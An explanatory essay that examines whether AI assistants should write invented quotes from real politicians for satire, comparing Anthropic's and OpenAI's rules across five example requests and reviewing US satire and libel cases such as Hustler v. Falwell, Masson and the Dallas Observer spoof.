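# Should AI assistants write invented quotes from real politicians for satire?

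## What is being asked for, and who decides

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are general-purpose models that answer requests in conversation. People use them to write jokes, and many political jokes work by attributing invented words to a politician. A user might want a mock victory speech, a spoof news report, or one silly sentence to send to a friend.

Satire is humour that criticises people or institutions, often by exaggeration. Parody is satire that imitates the form or voice of its target. A mock speech is parody, while a cartoon of a minister asleep at a desk is satire but probably not parody. An invented quote is a statement attributed to a real, named person who never made it. Parody of politicians and forgery both rely heavily on invented quotes, and the same quote can serve as either, depending on how it reads and where someone posts it.

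### Invented quotes and their neighbours

Suppose a politician, Candidate A, tells a rally, "We will look at the bus budget in the spring." A reporter who writes that Candidate A promised to review spending on buses is paraphrasing, or putting Candidate A's meaning in the reporter's own words. If a second reporter mishears and prints "We will cut the bus budget in the spring" as a direct quote, that is a misquotation. It distorts something Candidate A did say, and a recording of the rally would show the error. An invented quote has no original statement behind it. An example is a speech, written at a user's request, in which Candidate A blames buses for encouraging people to go places.

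Language models also produce false quotes by accident. A user asks what Candidate A thinks about buses, and the assistant writes a fluent sentence, puts it in quotation marks and presents it as real. The words could match a satirist's exactly, but only the user who asked for a joke knows the quote is false. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the maker of ChatGPT wants its models to behave, separates the two cases. Inaccurate and damaging information about a person comes under "execution errors", which the model should reduce by checking its facts and admitting doubt. Requests that would do harm if the model followed them come under "harmful instructions". Satirical quotes raise this second problem, which greater accuracy doesn't solve, because somebody has to decide whether the model should do what the user asks.

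A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, audio recording or video of a real person. A written quote has no lip movements or background noise for an expert to examine, and a reader can judge it only by its wording and context. The *Usage Policy* that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sets for its customers lists fabricated statements and synthetic media as separate items within one prohibition. The two are not fully separate in practice, since a quote written by an assistant can later become the script for a cloned voice.

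### Five requests about Candidate A

People arguing about satire quickly misunderstand each other when one has a talking-dog sketch in mind and the other a forged confession. Using the same five example requests throughout helps prevent this. In each, Candidate A stands in for a real politician running for office.

1. The mock speech. A user who runs a humour site, with a label on every page, wants an absurd speech in which Candidate A promises to move the coast inland so that every town gets a beach.
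2. The news parody. A user wants a deadpan news report with several quotes, in which Candidate A explains the need for a committee to find out what happened to the last committee.
3. The bare sentence. A user wants one believable remark by Candidate A about pensions, "as a joke", with no headline or setting around it. "Pensioners have had it easy for too long" would do.
4. The fake post. A user wants a similar remark in the layout of Candidate A's own social media post, complete with name, account handle and time.
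5. The fifty variants. A user wants fifty differently worded versions of a believable Candidate A quote, to post in the week before the vote.

Six features vary across these requests.

| Request | Plausibility | Disclosure | Format | Number | Timing | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock speech | Very low | Site label and absurd content | Speech | One speech | Any time | Humour site |
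| News parody | Middling | Only the comic premise | News report | Several quotes | Any time | Parody |
| Bare sentence | High | None | Loose sentence | One | Any time | "As a joke" |
| Fake post | High | None | Candidate's own post | One | Any time | Not given |
| Fifty variants | High | None | Short posts | Fifty | Week before the vote | Posting |

A quote is plausible if a reader who sees it without context could believe that Candidate A said it. Disclosure is a statement or unmistakable sign, in the text or around it, that the quote is invented. The mock speech starts with two safeguards, the humour site's label and the absurdity of the inland beaches, but only the absurdity is sure to remain when someone copies the speech elsewhere. Disclosure is more awkward for the news parody, because the joke depends on a serious tone and a large label at the top spoils some of it.

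Format can make an invented quote more believable. A sentence about pensions looks more like a record of something the politician said when it appears beside a handle and a time stamp. A long list of quotes doesn't prove bad intent, because a comedy writer may well draft fifty lines to keep one. The fifty variants differ because the user means to post them all. Timing matters because a correction needs time to reach the people who saw the original, and a week before a vote leaves little time for that.

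Stated purpose is the weakest of the six, because someone who wants to pass off a fake quote as real can type "as a joke" just as easily as someone writing satire.

The features can also occur separately. The fake post could have the word PARODY in its first line, or the user with fifty variants could want them for a comedy night long after the election. Much of the disagreement over what assistants should do is about which feature should matter most.

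### What the model can and cannot know

An assistant has only the conversation and whatever the company has added to it to go on. After it answers, it doesn't learn where its text goes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant "rarely knows" a user's intent, how its text will be used later, or what safeguards exist outside the model.

Three users might type the same request for the bare sentence about pensions. One sends it to a brother who follows politics and gets the joke. Another, a teacher, puts it on a slide for a lesson about checking sources. The third pastes it under a photograph of Candidate A and posts it to a neighbourhood group without comment. Because the requests are identical, the model has no grounds for answering the teacher differently from the third user. Any rule for the assistant therefore applies to everyone who sends that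 request, and choosing one requires a guess about what they will do with the quote.

The assistant can ask where the text will appear. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists asking clarifying questions among the default behaviours, along with assuming the best intentions. The question might remind an honest user to add a label, but it will not catch a dishonest one, who can just answer "a humour site".

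Businesses reach the same models through an API, which lets their own software send requests, and the model then has even less information. OpenAI states that the assistant cannot tell whether a separate end user exists, or how its output relates to what that user sees. A request for the news parody might come from a satirical magazine with an editor or from a script that posts whatever the model returns.

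A model can only partly tell from a request how many quotes a user is collecting and how close an election is. It can see the number when a user asks for fifty variants in one message, but not when the user sends the bare sentence in fifty separate conversations, each of which looks harmless. The Claude apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, but those instructions do not extend to the API. The date is also of little use to a model that does not know when Candidate A's voters go to the polls. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives May 2026 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge, so the model would not know about a by-election announced in September unless it searched the web or the user mentioned the vote.

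### The layers that produce an answer

Whether an AI assistant agrees or refuses to write an invented quote depends on several layers of instructions, which different people write at different times. People tend to say that "ChatGPT refused" or "Claude agreed", as if a single mind had made the decision.

A company's usage policy sets out what people may do with its products. Anthropic's applies to app users, developers, businesses, and the customers of those businesses, and it exempts clearly disclosed parody from its ban on impersonation. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the user or slow, limit, or close off their access. This layer has the best chance of catching the user who spreads fifty variants over fifty conversations, because Anthropic monitors use of its products and can detect patterns across an account that aren't visible in any single conversation.

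OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. A request for the mock speech is a user instruction, so the model should follow it unless a higher-ranking rule or instruction prevents it. Whether a rule on invented quotes blocks the request therefore depends on how high OpenAI has ranked that rule. The rules can also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026.

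Training turns such a document into behaviour imperfectly. OpenAI says the Model Spec may run up to about three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that training can teach the wrong lesson or fail to cover unusual cases. A deadpan parody of a local candidate may be one such case. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used other language models to judge how well the answers complied. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, averaged 79 per cent adherence but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models in general did better on avoiding judgemental refusals. Those two instructions can conflict when a user asks for political satire. The exact figures are dated, since OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, but they are a good reason not to assume that a published rule describes what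 users get.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite it without retraining the model. Anthropic published two versions for Claude Opus 5, on 30 October and 9 November 2026. When tests of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models found weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and in child safety, Anthropic largely addressed them by updating the prompt for its app. The prompt matters a good deal for invented quotes, because the November version for Opus 5 steers the model away from persuasive content with fictional quotes from real public figures, as does Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Yet Anthropic also tells Opus 5 to help by default and to decline only when it sees a concrete risk of serious harm. It is not obvious how a model should reconcile those two instructions when someone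 asks for the mock speech.

These prompts belong to the consumer apps, so a developer who sends the mock speech to the same model through the API may get a different answer. The published prompts are also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the blogger Simon Willison reports asking Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt. The model described further blocks of instructions that the company adds depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is not the best evidence, but this one did explain where the missing rule had come from.

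Automatic filters run alongside the conversation. They can block an answer, though Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Filters can also act less visibly. In Claude's apps, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can trigger a warning that Anthropic inserts into the conversation for the model to read. When users ask the Fable models about some sensitive topics, Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic built this rerouting for dangers such as cyberattacks, and reported that it happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

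The last layer is the business that builds on the model. A satirical magazine could set up a writing tool and tell the model that every text will appear under a parody banner, though the model cannot check that the banner exists. A bank could tell its customer-service assistant to avoid politics altogether, which would rule out a mock speech whether or not it could deceive anyone. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude here, reasoning that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors.

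A user who receives a refusal usually cannot tell which layer produced it, and neither can a researcher who tests a model through the API and draws conclusions about the app.

### Four answers

There are four competing positions on what the layers should together allow. The first is that an assistant should write invented quotes as freely as a human satirist would, and leave responsibility for publication with whoever publishes them. The second is that it should refuse every request for invented quotes from a real politician, whatever the wording or purpose. The third is that it should help when the text itself makes it unmistakable that the quote is a joke, and otherwise change the text or decline. The fourth is that a stricter rule should apply during an election window, a fixed period around a vote, than during the rest of the year.

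## What the AI companies' rules say

Anthropic's usage policy permits labelled parody, so a humour writer who asks Claude for the mock speech about inland beaches breaks no rule. In the Claude app, though, Anthropic's system prompt discourages the model from writing it. OpenAI's main rule on political persuasion concerns the audience a message targets, not parody.

### Anthropic's exemption for parody

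Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. In the section on disinformation, the company forbids impersonating real individuals "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". It adds: "This does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction."

Satirists need that exemption because inventing a quote from Candidate A means deliberately and falsely attributing content to that candidate. Someone could argue that a speech about moving the coast attributes nothing to anyone, since no sensible reader would think it was real. That may be right, but a humour site that labels every page doesn't have to rely on that argument.

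The exemption is harder to apply to a joke without a label, because Anthropic does not define "clearly disclosed". The news parody about the committee has only a comic premise, which most people will spot if they read far enough. It is exempt only if an obvious joke counts as disclosed even when the reader isn't told. I expect most people would disclose something by stating it, which favours a label.

 

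Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic requires businesses with consumer chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, at the start of each session or in the interface. But the parody exemption includes no such detail about where a notice should go or what it should contain.

The chatbot rule also applies to satirical chatbots, so a comedian who builds a bot that answers questions in Candidate A's voice has to tell users that it is an AI. Since a real campaign might run its own bot, users can't tell from that notice alone who built the bot or that it is a joke.

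### Fabricated statements

In its section on democratic processes, Anthropic also bans content that would "falsely appear to come from" candidates, campaigns, officials, election bodies or news outlets. Its examples are "fabricated statements, endorsements, or synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic".

The last four words of that list could apply to all three items or only to synthetic media. A label can exempt a deepfake on either reading, but it can exempt a fabricated statement only if the words apply to all three items.

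The narrower reading is more likely, because "disclosed as synthetic" makes sense for a video but much less sense for a sentence. A genuine statement from Candidate A is synthetic if a speechwriter drafted it with Claude, and a forger can make up a quote without using AI. Readers need to know whether Candidate A said the quote, and a note that it was "written with AI" doesn't tell them.

Even on the narrower reading, Anthropic doesn't ban labelled satire. Anthropic gives fabricated statements as an example of content that falsely appears to come from a candidate. A mock speech under a parody banner doesn't appear to come from the candidate, so it falls outside that category.

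The ambiguity matters more for the fake post if its first line contains the word PARODY. The post would still show Candidate A's name and handle and a time stamp, so the label would be the only sign that Candidate A didn't write it. If a label is enough to make any fabricated statement acceptable, the post is allowed. Otherwise somebody has to judge whether the post as a whole still looks like Candidate A's own, and the answer may change if a reader crops the label out of a screenshot.

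The parody exemption probably does not apply to the section on democratic processes. The exemption begins with "This", which most naturally refers to the impersonation clause just before it. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic writes "This section does not prohibit" when it wants a wider exemption, as for authorised security research and tracking that people have agreed to. It included no similar wording in the section on democratic processes.

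But it would be strange to exempt labelled satire from the general ban on impersonation and then forbid it for politicians, whom satirists mock more than almost anyone. Anthropic can allow such satire without extending the exemption, because labelled satire does not falsely appear to be genuine.

An absurd premise may be enough for the unlabelled news parody to satisfy the democratic-processes clause, which only requires that the report not look real, but the disinformation clause may require disclosure. Both clauses apply, so the writer has to satisfy the stricter one. Using a real newspaper's name and layout would create a further problem, because the ban on false appearances covers news outlets as well as candidates.

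### Clauses that mention no exemption

The next clause has the broadest wording. It bans "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts, including about candidates", with no exception for labeled content, and it applies even if no one could be fooled. Taken literally, it covers the mock speech, since Candidate A has made no promise about beaches.

Anthropic can't intend that, since it expressly protects satire a few sections earlier. A joke also isn't "information" in the ordinary sense. But a cautious reader could cite the literal wording to refuse almost any invented quote, and Anthropic could easily have repeated the exemption here.

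Anthropic also forbids people to use its products to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" individuals, and makes no exception for public figures. Plenty of political satire is meant to humiliate someone. The surrounding clauses deal with self-harm, eating disorders and intimate images, which suggests that Anthropic meant to prohibit bullying rather than jokes about politicians. But Anthropic doesn't state that distinction, so a satirist has to rely on the context.

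The new enforcement wording makes doubtful cases riskier. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to act if it learned that a user had violated the policy, but can now act on suspicion. The new wording also adds milder penalties, a warning or a limit, so a writer whose news parody looks suspicious won't necessarily lose the account.

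### How the wording changed

Rijo lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, effective 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. Over that period, the rules on political writing became much looser and the rules on deception became more specific.

Anthropic's usage policy of 6 June 2024 prohibited using Claude to lobby or to promote any political candidate, party, issue or position. Satirists often have a position, so a mock speech that ridicules Candidate A's pension plans could count as advocacy against those plans and break the rule, even if nobody would mistake it for a real speech.

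The impersonation clause in that version had no exemption for satire. It prohibited people from impersonating real entities to attribute content falsely "without consent or legal right". Candidate A is unlikely to consent to the beach speech, so the writer would have needed a legal right to publish it. Whether the writer has that right depends on the country and sometimes on a court, so it is a poor test for a model that sees only the user's message.

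Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains why the company gave up the blanket restriction. Anthropic had thought the restriction appropriate while the effect of AI-generated content on democratic processes was unknown, but users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The company decided instead to restrict uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or target voters and campaigns. The update does not mention satire, though satire benefits from any rule that doesn't restrict ordinary political writing.

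Anthropic's September 2025 policy kept the old impersonation clause, including its test of consent or legal right. It added a ban on political content designed to deceive or mislead voters, giving synthetic media of political figures as the example. The ban covered written quotes designed to deceive but did not mention them specifically. The phrase "fabricated statements" does not appear in that section or its June 2024 predecessor.

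The November 2026 version added the explicit protection for satire and the explicit reference to fabricated statements. It also removed the test of consent or legal right from the impersonation clause, which now depends on what the audience is told. A user no longer has to know parody law to apply the clause, although Anthropic separately requires everyone to obey the laws of their jurisdiction.

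According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules. The company had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It had already banned this, but the rules were spread across four sections, so it collected them in a new section on deceptive campaigns.

The new section bans fake personas, accounts and media outlets that people create "in order to mislead". A satirical newspaper with an invented name doesn't break this rule if its editors want readers to get the joke. The user with fifty variants would break it by posting them through the accounts of several invented pensioners, because the accounts would mislead people about how many pensioners had taken offence. Anthropic also bans tools for "scaled impersonation" and the use of several accounts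 to avoid detection.

Two other changes loosened the rules. Anthropic removed its ban on personalised vote and campaign targeting, Rijo reports, and it took automatically published media content off its list of high-risk uses. The previous version required human review and AI disclosure for uses on that list. A satirical site that lets Claude write and publish mock speeches without an editor is no longer in a high-risk category, though it still needs to make the parody clear.

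### The instruction in Claude's system prompts

Anthropic's published system prompts contain a much less permissive rule. According to the prompt of 16 April 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude is happy to write creative content about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". Claude also "avoids writing persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures".

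The wording is older than that model and was in Anthropic's published prompts by September 2025. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated 9 June, combines the two sentences into one with no real change in meaning. The instruction was still in the Fable 5.1 prompt and in the Opus 5 prompt dated 9 November 2026, three days before the policy with the parody exemption took effect. Opus 5 was no longer the newest Opus model by then, since the same prompt mentions Opus 5.5.

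The first half of Anthropic's rule, which steers Claude away from creative content about real, named public figures, probably affects satire more than the second half, which covers fictional quotes in persuasive content. "Persuasive content" suggests a campaign leaflet or an opinion column with a made-up endorsement. The mock speech about moving the coast isn't persuasive in that sense, but it is creative content about a real, named public figure, so the first half applies whether or not the speech contains a quote. It would also apply to a limerick about Candidate A's umbrella.

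"Content" in the first half most naturally means creative writing about real people, since the sentence starts with creative writing about fictional characters. It can't mean all content, because then Claude couldn't write a short biography. In the same prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model to describe politicians' backgrounds, positions and actions when people ask.

"Avoids" is also weaker than the language Anthropic uses for other subjects. The company tells Opus 5 that it "NEVER" creates romantic or sexual content involving minors, and that it does not write malicious code "even with an ostensibly good reason such as education". "Avoids" presumably allows exceptions, but Anthropic doesn't list any, so Claude has to decide whether a parody label justifies one.

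Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to help by default and adds that requests which are merely "edgy, hypothetical, playful, or uncomfortable" do not justify a refusal. This favours the satirist, since the mock speech is clearly playful. The June prompt for Fable 5 has no such paragraph, so a user might reasonably expect Opus 5 to be more likely to write the speech, although training could easily outweigh the difference.

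The instruction on public figures comes with no explanation or example. Willison describes a far more detailed new section on copyright in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt, which gives a cut-off year for old songs and a worked example about a child's birthday banner. Willison's summary of the changes from Fable 5 also covers drugs and rude users but doesn't mention public figures, so Anthropic evidently revised much of the prompt without changing this instruction.

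Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of humour built on stereotypes, including stereotypes of majority groups, which might rule out mocking Candidate A only for coming from a particular region. It asks Claude to end persuasive political writing with opposing perspectives or factual disputes. If Claude applied this to satire, a mock speech might end with a balanced account of coastal engineering, which would stop being funny after the first time.

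Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports near-perfect results on 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Its examples of legitimate requests are campaign content and civic engagement resources. It gives no example of satire, so the results do not establish how Claude handles satirical quotes invented for real politicians.

### OpenAI's rule on targeting

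OpenAI's usage policies ban impersonation and scaled campaign messaging. The 2025 version of its Model Spec allows general persuasive political content, including criticism of a public figure, but not content crafted to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group for political ends. This rule permits an essay against Candidate A's bus policy, but not a version written to play on the loneliness of elderly widows in one town.

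OpenAI's targeting rule doesn't prohibit the mock speech, because the speech is general political content. Unfortunately, it also doesn't prohibit the sentence "Pensioners have had it easy for too long" on its own. The sentence is about a group, but the user hasn't asked for a message tailored to that group, and the rule doesn't depend on whether Candidate A said it. To stop a forged quote meant for everyone, OpenAI has to rely on its impersonation ban and on the model's judgement about harmful instructions.

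Suppose the user wants the fifty variants tailored to different age groups and districts. The two companies' rules have diverged on this kind of request. Anthropic has dropped its specific ban on personalised targeting, so the main problem under its policy is that the quotes are fake. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the tailoring could be a problem even if every quote were genuine. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's policy governs customers while the Model Spec governs a model, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since 2025.

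The Model Spec's ranking of instructions helps satirists. In its example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. This suggests that a model should also understand a request for a mock speech as a request for comedy, not an accurate transcript, though that inference would not override a higher-ranking rule against harm.

These rules don't reliably predict what a model will write. GPT-4.1's weaker result on political manipulation in *SpecEval* suggests that political rules are among the harder ones to train into a model, though political manipulation is a much wider category than invented quotes.

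### The rules applied to the five requests

In the table, "stated" means the result follows fairly directly from the company's wording, and "inferred" means reaching the result requires interpreting that wording. The Claude app column uses the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026.

| Request | Anthropic's usage policy | Claude app prompt | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock speech | Allowed with the site's label (stated) | Discouraged as creative content about a public figure (stated), but playfulness favours helping (inferred) | Allowed as general political content (inferred) |
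| News parody | Uncertain without a label (inferred) | Discouraged for the same reason (stated) | Probably allowed (inferred) |
| Bare sentence | Barred if the user passes it off as real (stated); "as a joke" in the request does not inform later readers (inferred) | Discouraged, more strongly if persuasive (inferred) | Outside the targeting rule; the impersonation ban may apply (inferred) |
| Fake post | Barred if it looks like Candidate A's own post (stated) | Discouraged (inferred) | Probably barred as impersonation (inferred) |
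| Fifty variants | Barred as fabricated statements if they look real (stated) | Discouraged (inferred) | Barred if tailored to exploit particular groups (stated); otherwise probably barred as scaled campaign messaging (inferred) |

Anthropic's usage policy distinguishes the labelled mock speech from the fake post quite well, and most of the doubt is about the news parody. The app prompt barely distinguishes them, because it applies regardless of whether a quote is plausible, whether it has a label, or how many versions the user wants. Adding PARODY to the top of the fake post gives the user a better case under the policy, but doesn't change how the app's instruction about public figures applies.

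## The case for writing them as a human satirist would

A comedy writer working on Candidate A's speech about the inland beaches would worry whether it was funny, and probably not whether to write it at all. Supporters of the permissive view want assistants to work the same way. They argue that satirists have always invented words for powerful people and that the public is better off for it. They also think a writing tool shouldn't restrict its users more than the law does.

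How much an assistant could write under this approach depends on the law. Most of the useful cases are American, and several are about words the target never said.

### An old method

Satirists have invented lines for real people since at least 423 BC, when Aristophanes put Socrates on stage in *The Clouds*. Their targets have objected for nearly as long. In Plato's account of his trial 24 years later, Socrates complains about the play.

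The D.C. Circuit's *Farah, et al. v. Esquire Magazine, et al* (2013), a federal appeals ruling on a spoof news story, also draws on this history. It cites Daniel Defoe's *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, an anonymous pamphlet that mocked religious persecution by pretending to favour it. The church establishment he was ridiculing welcomed the pamphlet at first. The ruling also cites Benjamin Franklin's fictional speech by Polly Baker, an unwed mother on trial, which papers in England and America reprinted as news.

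Defoe named no speaker and Polly Baker did not exist, so although both satires fooled people, they are weaker precedents for inventing quotes from real people. A California case about a phony memo in a judge's name is a closer match. The Texas Supreme Court quoted that case in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004). The California court observed that some satire depends on attributing words to someone who never said them, and that readers get the joke when they notice how outrageous the words are.

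A columnist can write that Candidate A sets up committees to avoid making decisions, while the news parody has Candidate A call for yet another committee and lets readers make the criticism themselves. Robert Sack, a judge whose libel treatise the Texas court relied on, argued that someone who thinks a president is ineffective shouldn't have to say so outright. Invented images can express the same opinion more dramatically.

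The argument for satirizing the powerful in particular is that they chose public life and can easily answer back. Judge Wilkinson, whose dissent in the *Hustler* litigation the Texas court also quoted, added that voters can learn from how the targets react. If a minister demands an apology for the beach speech, for example, the public learns more from that demand than from the speech.

### The fake interview with Jerry Falwell

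In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a parody of an advertisement for Campari. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked about their "first time", which turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. *Hustler* copied the layout and ran an invented interview with Jerry Falwell, a well-known minister and political commentator, in which he described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom of the page labelled it a parody not to be taken seriously, and the table of contents listed it as fiction.

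Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about him. But it awarded him $100,000 for emotional distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from each of the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt. An appeals court upheld the award, ruling that Flynt had acted intentionally or recklessly and that it didn't matter whether the parody was believable.

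The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1988, with no justice dissenting. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress over a publication like this one without showing that it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice". That term, from the 1964 libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan*, means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Spite is irrelevant to that test, so it made no difference that Flynt had testified that he wanted to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity.

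Falwell's lawyers argued that the parody was too outrageous to deserve the protection that political cartoons enjoy. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that it was a poor relation of those cartoons, and wrote that public debate would lose little if courts had a principled way to separate the two. But he doubted that such a way existed, and he was sure that the word "outrageous" did not provide one, since jurors could use it to punish opinions or tastes they disliked. He pointed to many unfair and wounding cartoons, including one of George Washington as an ass, and concluded that American politics would have been poorer without them.

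This reasoning is very useful to satirists, but the ruling is narrower than people sometimes assume. The Supreme Court accepted the jury's finding that no one could reasonably believe the interview. Justice White wrote in his concurrence that, because of this finding, the *Sullivan* rule had little to do with the case. *Hustler* therefore protects cruel invented words that no one could reasonably believe, but a believable invented quote raises a different problem.

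### What quotation marks tell a reader

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) deals with believable quotes, though not with satire. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives, and wrote a long, unflattering profile of him. Masson sued over six passages. In one, he appeared to say he had been "like an intellectual gigolo" to two senior analysts. That phrase did not appear anywhere in more than 40 hours of tape. On the tape, Masson said the analysts saw him as "a private asset but a public liability". Malcolm maintained that she had not recorded every conversation.

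The justices explained that readers usually take quotation marks to mean they are getting the speaker's own words, not an author's interpretation. A fabricated quote can then damage someone in two ways. It can assert a false fact, as when an official appears to admit to a criminal conviction that never happened. It can also make the speaker seem to hold an unpleasant attitude that they don't hold, whether or not the quote contains any checkable fact. "Pensioners have had it easy for too long" would hurt Candidate A in the second way, regardless of whether pensioners have had it easy.

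The justices added that people readily believe a quote that makes its speaker look bad, because few of us invent admissions against ourselves. This probably explains much of why invented quotes appeal both to forgers and to satirists, who want their targets to condemn themselves.

Masson wanted any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax to count as a knowing falsehood. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because reporters routinely tidy up speech, and asked whether the change materially altered the meaning. Dropping an "um" from Candidate A's remark about the bus budget would not, but replacing "look at" with "cut" would. A reporter who misheard the word would not have known the quote was false, so the error alone would not establish actual malice.

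Five of the six passages differed enough from the tapes for a jury to consider them, though Masson eventually lost. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

The justices acknowledged that quotation marks don't always signal real speech, which is the most helpful part of the opinion for satirists. They cited a television review containing a hypothetical conversation between a station executive and a producer, which no reasonable reader would have taken for a transcript. They also mentioned docudrama and historical fiction. Malcolm's article contained no such clue, and it appeared in a magazine with a reputation for scrupulous accuracy. Readers would presumably have taken the same words differently in a satirical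 magazine.

### Two news parodies

In *Isaacks*, Texas judges had to decide whether clues inside a spoof news report were enough to show readers that it was satire. In 1999 a judge in Denton County ordered a 13-year-old boy detained for writing a violent Halloween story for school. His teacher had given the story full marks. The *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, responded with a deadpan spoof in which a six-year-old was arrested for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*.

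Almost every quote in the article was fake, but most of the people quoted were real. It had Judge Darlene Whitten call any hint of school violence "reason enough for panic and overreaction". It had the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, say he had considered trying the girl as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits". It also had George W. Bush, then the governor, explain that zero tolerance meant tolerating nothing. The *Observer* ran the article under the heading "News", with no label identifying it as satire. Whitten and Isaacks sued, though Bush didn't.

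The press-freedom group RCFP reported that several readers, a radio host and a university newspaper took the story as true. Two lower courts let the libel claim go ahead, and the appeals court held that the article gave a reasonable reader no notice that it was satire.

The Texas Supreme Court threw the case out. Using the reasonable-reader test, it asked whether a reader of ordinary intelligence, taking the article as a whole and in context, could reasonably understand it as stating actual facts. Polling real readers doesn't settle this, since some of them will always miss the joke, and neither does the reaction of someone who stops after two paragraphs. A reasonable reader would notice that the six-year-old discussed Salinger and Twain, that officers shackled her ankles partly because she had been reprimanded for sitting on her feet, and that a religious group in the story had the acronym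 GOOF. That reader would also know that the *Observer* was irreverent and had published spoofs before, and would recognise the recent controversy.

A disclaimer would have helped, but the court treated it as one signal among many. A parody label also doesn't automatically protect the publisher of a text that otherwise reads as a factual accusation.

Whitten and Isaacks also argued that every satirist acts with actual malice, because a satirist always knows the quotes are false. Applied literally, that would make the rule useless for satire, and *Hustler* would have been decided the other way. The Texas court therefore adjusted the test for satire. A publisher acts with actual malice if it knows that the piece could reasonably be read as fact, or recklessly disregards that possibility.

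The writer, Rose Farley, and an editor discussed whether to fool readers or let them in on the joke, and decided to let them in. They made the girl six because nobody can detain a child that young. The editor-in-chief, Julie Lyons, read a draft and asked for changes to make it funnier and more obviously satirical. After publication, Lyons answered readers who asked about the story and added a satire heading online.

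These habits matter for the permissive view because they are part of what a human satirist does. An assistant that wrote any quote on request would be doing only part of Farley's job.

*Farah* went further, since the joke was thinner and the alleged damage greater. In May 2011 *Esquire*'s politics blog falsely reported that the publisher Joseph Farah was recalling and pulping a new book that argued Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. The post also invented an admission by Farah that he had found factual errors in the book. According to Farah and the book's author, Jerome Corsi, customers asked for refunds and bookshops pulled the book. About 90 minutes after the post appeared, *Esquire* added a note that it was satire, "for those who didn't figure it out yet". The two men sued for more than $120 million.

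The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims. Obama had released his full birth certificate three weeks before the book came out, and Farah had kept promoting it anyway. Readers of a politics blog, who would have followed the subject, would therefore have found it hard to believe that he had suddenly changed his mind the day after publication. The post also credited Corsi with an obviously fake book about a moon-landing cover-up and quoted an anonymous source who swore far more than sources usually do in news reports. Farah himself had recognized the post as parody at once, though he thought it was a poor one.

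The judges asked what a reasonable reader would conclude "after time for reflection", which is a generous standard. A bookseller who has just seen a "BREAKING" headline may act before reflecting, and by Farah's account some did. The case ended before trial, so no court decided how much damage the post had caused. But under this test *Esquire* would have won even if every allegation about the bookshops was true, so a victory in court is poor evidence that a parody deceived nobody.

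### The Parma police page and The Onion's brief

Anthony Novak's joke was much closer to the fake post. In 2016 he made a Facebook page that copied the name and profile picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio, and published half a dozen mock announcements in less than a day, including one for free abortions in a police van. He deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake, and when the real department posted a warning about it, he copied the warning onto his page.

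Eleven people called the police about the page. Officers arrested Novak under a law against using a computer to disrupt police functions, and he spent four days in jail before making bond. A jury acquitted him, and he sued the officers and the city.

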